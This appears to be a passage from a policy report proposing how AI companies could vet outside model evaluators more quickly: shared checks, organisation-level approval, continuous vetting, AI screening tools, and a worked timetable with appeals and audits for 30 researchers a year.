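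It is also unknown how often agencies accept each other's decisions. GAO found the data from fiscal 2019 to 2021 too unreliable to tell. The Treasury, for example, reported separately for each of its bureaus in the first half of fiscal 2019 and then as a single department. Two of the five agencies that GAO examined closely had not reported how often they found people ineligible for a transfer. ODNI officials did not know how many agencies were supposed to send them data.

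The rules also let an agency decline to rely on an earlier investigation if relevant new information has come up or if the investigation is more than seven years old. Both exceptions are sensible, but a cautious official can probably find something that counts as relevant new information about almost anyone.

No AI companies seem to have announced that they accept each other's checks. METR's staff, who work with both OpenAI and Anthropic, are an obvious group to start with. To rely on another company's check of a researcher, a company would need to know what was checked, when, and how far back the check went, not just that she passed, since the first company may have looked only at her passport. It would also need her consent and a way to confirm that the record is genuine.

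A researcher's identity, degrees and past jobs are the same whichever company asks, but her conflicts of interest depend on the company. Someone who consults for Anthropic may be a good evaluator there and a problem at OpenAI. Each company would therefore have to repeat the conflict-of-interest part of the check, which should take a day or two.

Companies should be wary of sharing refusals with each other, because one company's mistake, or its dislike of a critical evaluator, could then shut a researcher out of the whole field. Sharing only approvals, and only when the researcher asks, would be safer. A researcher refused for good reason could still apply to another company, but she would have no approval to show and would face a full check.

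A company that relies on another's careless check could lose secrets, so it should redo a sample of the other company's checks, perhaps one in ten, and stop accepting them if it finds serious gaps. It should also count how often its staff repeat a check they were supposed to accept, because the agreement has little effect if they usually do.

Government vetting could cover some of what companies cannot check themselves. The White House memorandum directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing companies to protect AI technology, and lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one possible form of help. But it does not specify whom the agencies would vet or what they would tell the company. If an agency answered only "no", neither the company nor the researcher could tell whether the agency had mistaken her for someone else.

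### Vetting the organisation once

A company can go further and approve an evaluator's whole organisation. It would check how the organisation screens its staff, protects its computers and earns its money, then let the organisation take responsibility for the people it sends.

The United States does something like this with paperwork, though not with security vetting. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, agencies can borrow staff from universities and nonprofits that the government has certified as eligible. LawAI reports that the certification is permanent and may apply across the government. But an organisation can't be certified until an agency wants to borrow a particular person from it, so the first person from each organisation has to wait for the certification.

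The Pentagon is also trying to speed up clearances for small companies. Vincent (2026), in *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*, reported in September that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, would test a new kind of contract for startups. The unit was still preparing to invite proposals, so there were no results yet.

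The time saved depends on how many people each organisation sends. Suppose a security officer needs 10 hours for a full check on one researcher, or 25 hours to review an organisation and then one hour for each of its researchers. Reviewing the organisation first takes a total of 31 hours instead of 60 for a team of six, but 27 instead of 20 for a team of two. It starts to save time at three people (28 hours instead of 30). If the review is valid for more than one test, later tests take only an hour per person.

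An independent researcher gains nothing from this, and she will get fewer invitations, however good her work is, if most go to approved organisations because they can start sooner. LawAI points out that independent researchers often have unusual careers, sometimes with no degree beyond a bachelor's, and that standard government hiring filters may overlook them. A university or nonprofit could vouch for her, but it would need to know her first. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act requires a borrowed person to have worked for the lending organisation for at least 90 days, and a company that copied this rule would exclude a newly affiliated researcher from most tests. The company should keep a route for individuals, with the same deadlines.

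Organisations also have a reason to pass their own staff, since a researcher who fails can't do the work the organisation has promised. The USIS case showed what can happen when a checker benefits from finishing cases quickly. The company should therefore ask to see the records behind a few randomly chosen approvals each year. An organisation that has never rejected anyone may hire carefully, or it may not be checking.

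### Continuous vetting and automation

Vetting can also delay people who passed it long ago. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in June 2026 DCSA stopped accepting requests for periodic rechecks, which continuous vetting has replaced. But continuous vetting produces the alerts that increased DCSA's inventory in 2026.

LaToya Coleman of the contractor ManTech told NISPPAC in September that unresolved alerts had kept some cleared employees from moving to new posts or programmes. She asked DCSA to publish expected processing times and to involve the security officers at contractors' sites. Involving them seems sensible, because DCSA said it had trouble reaching some of the people whose records had set off an alert, and their employer presumably knows how to reach them.

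Most alerts are minor. Jamison reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 in one quarter, with an average review time of 13 days. The department rated 92 percent as low risk and 2 percent, or about 10,000, as high risk. If each alert stays open for 13 days, roughly 70,000 are open at any moment (500,000 × 13/91). If reviewers took them in order of arrival, serious cases would wait behind thousands of low-risk ones.

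An AI company would have far fewer alerts than the government. At the government's rate, 30 researchers would produce one or two alerts a year that need action. The company can search sanctions lists every week and require researchers to report a new employer or funder. Someone has to be responsible for closing each alert, and the age of the oldest open alert is a good sign of whether they are doing so.

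AI may speed up the checks themselves. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quotes a DCSA official who described using AI "to make these little tiny decisions" and then passing them to a human. The "months to hours" claim probably describes particular steps, such as sorting records. It can't apply to whole investigations, because high-risk ones still took an average of 82 days in the quarter when the article appeared.

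Making one step much faster may not shorten the wait. Cutting a records search from 60 days to an hour saves no time if the interviews, which run alongside it, still take 70 days.

An organisation may also do more checks if each one takes less work. Graham (2026) reports in *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants* that the US Transportation Department is using AI to look for links between research grant applicants and potential foreign adversaries, as part of a deeper background check. A similar tool could save an AI company days of reading when an applicant has 200 papers and several hundred co-authors.

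Such a tool would flag many innocent people, because few applicants have anything to hide. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 applicants conceal a foreign employer, and that the tool catches nine of them but also flags 5 percent of the honest applicants. It flags about 59 people, of whom about 50 are honest. If a reviewer needs a week for each flag, the tool creates a new queue, probably made up largely of foreign researchers. If the reviewer trusts the tool and refuses everyone it flags, the company loses about 50 suitable people to stop nine.

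To find out which is happening, the company should record how often reviewers overrule the tool, with separate figures for foreign nationals. It should also slip in some invented cases with known answers, to check whether reviewers agree with the tool even when it is plainly wrong.

### A plan for 30 researchers a year

Suppose a company expects to admit 30 outside researchers in a year. Twelve come from three organisations, four from each, and the company will review those organisations. Ten have worked with the company before and need only a two-hour update. The remaining eight are newcomers who need the full 10-hour check.

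Before inviting anyone, the company publishes its criteria for each kind of access: what it will check, how far back it will look and what would normally lead to a refusal. It also lists things that don't matter, such as citizenship in itself or past marijuana use, so that suitable people don't rule themselves out.

The deadlines below follow the maximum waits suggested earlier for each kind of access. They are counted in calendar days from the day the researcher submits a complete form.

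| Deadline | What the company finishes | What the researcher can then use |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | Identity, employer and sanctions | The unreleased model with safeguards on |
| Day 7 | Experience and purpose of the work | The model with safeguards off, under live monitoring |
| Day 14 | Conflicts of interest, funders and references | Fine-tuning and some internal activations |
| Day 21 | Criminal records and full work history | White-box access, or a place on company premises |

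The company negotiates the contract during the same three weeks. If the company misses a deadline, the researcher keeps the access she already has, and a named manager must decide the case or explain the delay to her within two days. Approving applicants automatically after a missed deadline would be a mistake, because it would reward those who make their history hard to check.

One security officer can barely manage this. Reviewing the three organisations takes 75 hours, which she should finish before the invitations go out. Vetting the researchers then takes 112 hours: 12 for those from the organisations, 20 for those returning and 80 for the newcomers. At 40 hours a week, that is 14 working days, and the final deadline allows about 15. If she starts with the identity checks, at half an hour each, all 30 people can begin limited work after about two days. But a single difficult case would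 make her late, so the company would do better to invite two groups of 15 a month apart.

Foreign nationals follow the same timetable, with two additions. A lawyer checks at the start whether sanctions or export-control law limits what the company may show them. Because some countries are slow to issue criminal records, the company also accepts other evidence, such as a check by a previous employer or references from two people who worked with the researcher in that country, if a record has not arrived by day 14. If that evidence isn't enough for white-box access, the researcher keeps their current access until the record arrives. Someone who needs a visa to work on site can start through a remote interface.

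A specific tie, such as an undisclosed salary from a military laboratory, should count against an applicant, but her nationality should not. The company should ask everyone about such ties, since citizens can have them too.

Every refusal comes with written reasons that the researcher can answer. If the company tells her that it could not confirm her job from 2021 to 2023, she can send a payslip, which she would not know to do if it said only that she "did not meet security standards". The company will occasionally have to leave something out to protect a confidential referee or comply with the law, but it should tell her when it does.

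She can appeal to someone who took no part in the first decision and doesn't work on the model she wants to test. Someone outside the company would be better, because a company may be tempted to call a harsh critic a security risk. The appeal takes at most ten days. That is too slow to save her place in a one-week test, so if she wins, she gets the first suitable place in the next one.

People working to a deadline are tempted to skip steps, so a second officer redoes five of the 30 checks each year, chosen at random. If two of the five missed something important, the company should slow down until it knows why.

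At the end of the year, the company publishes how many people it invited and how many applied, withdrew, were refused or won an appeal. It also publishes the median and longest waits, counted both from the first request for information and from the complete form. In a typical year it might invite 36 people, of whom 33 apply, two withdraw and one is refused. Colleagues in such a small field might guess who was refused, so the company should publish refusals and appeals as three-year totals.

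The company should also publish how many of the 30 were newcomers and how many had no organisation behind them. If newcomers fall from eight to two over a few years while the median wait keeps getting shorter, the company has probably become faster mainly by inviting people it already knows.
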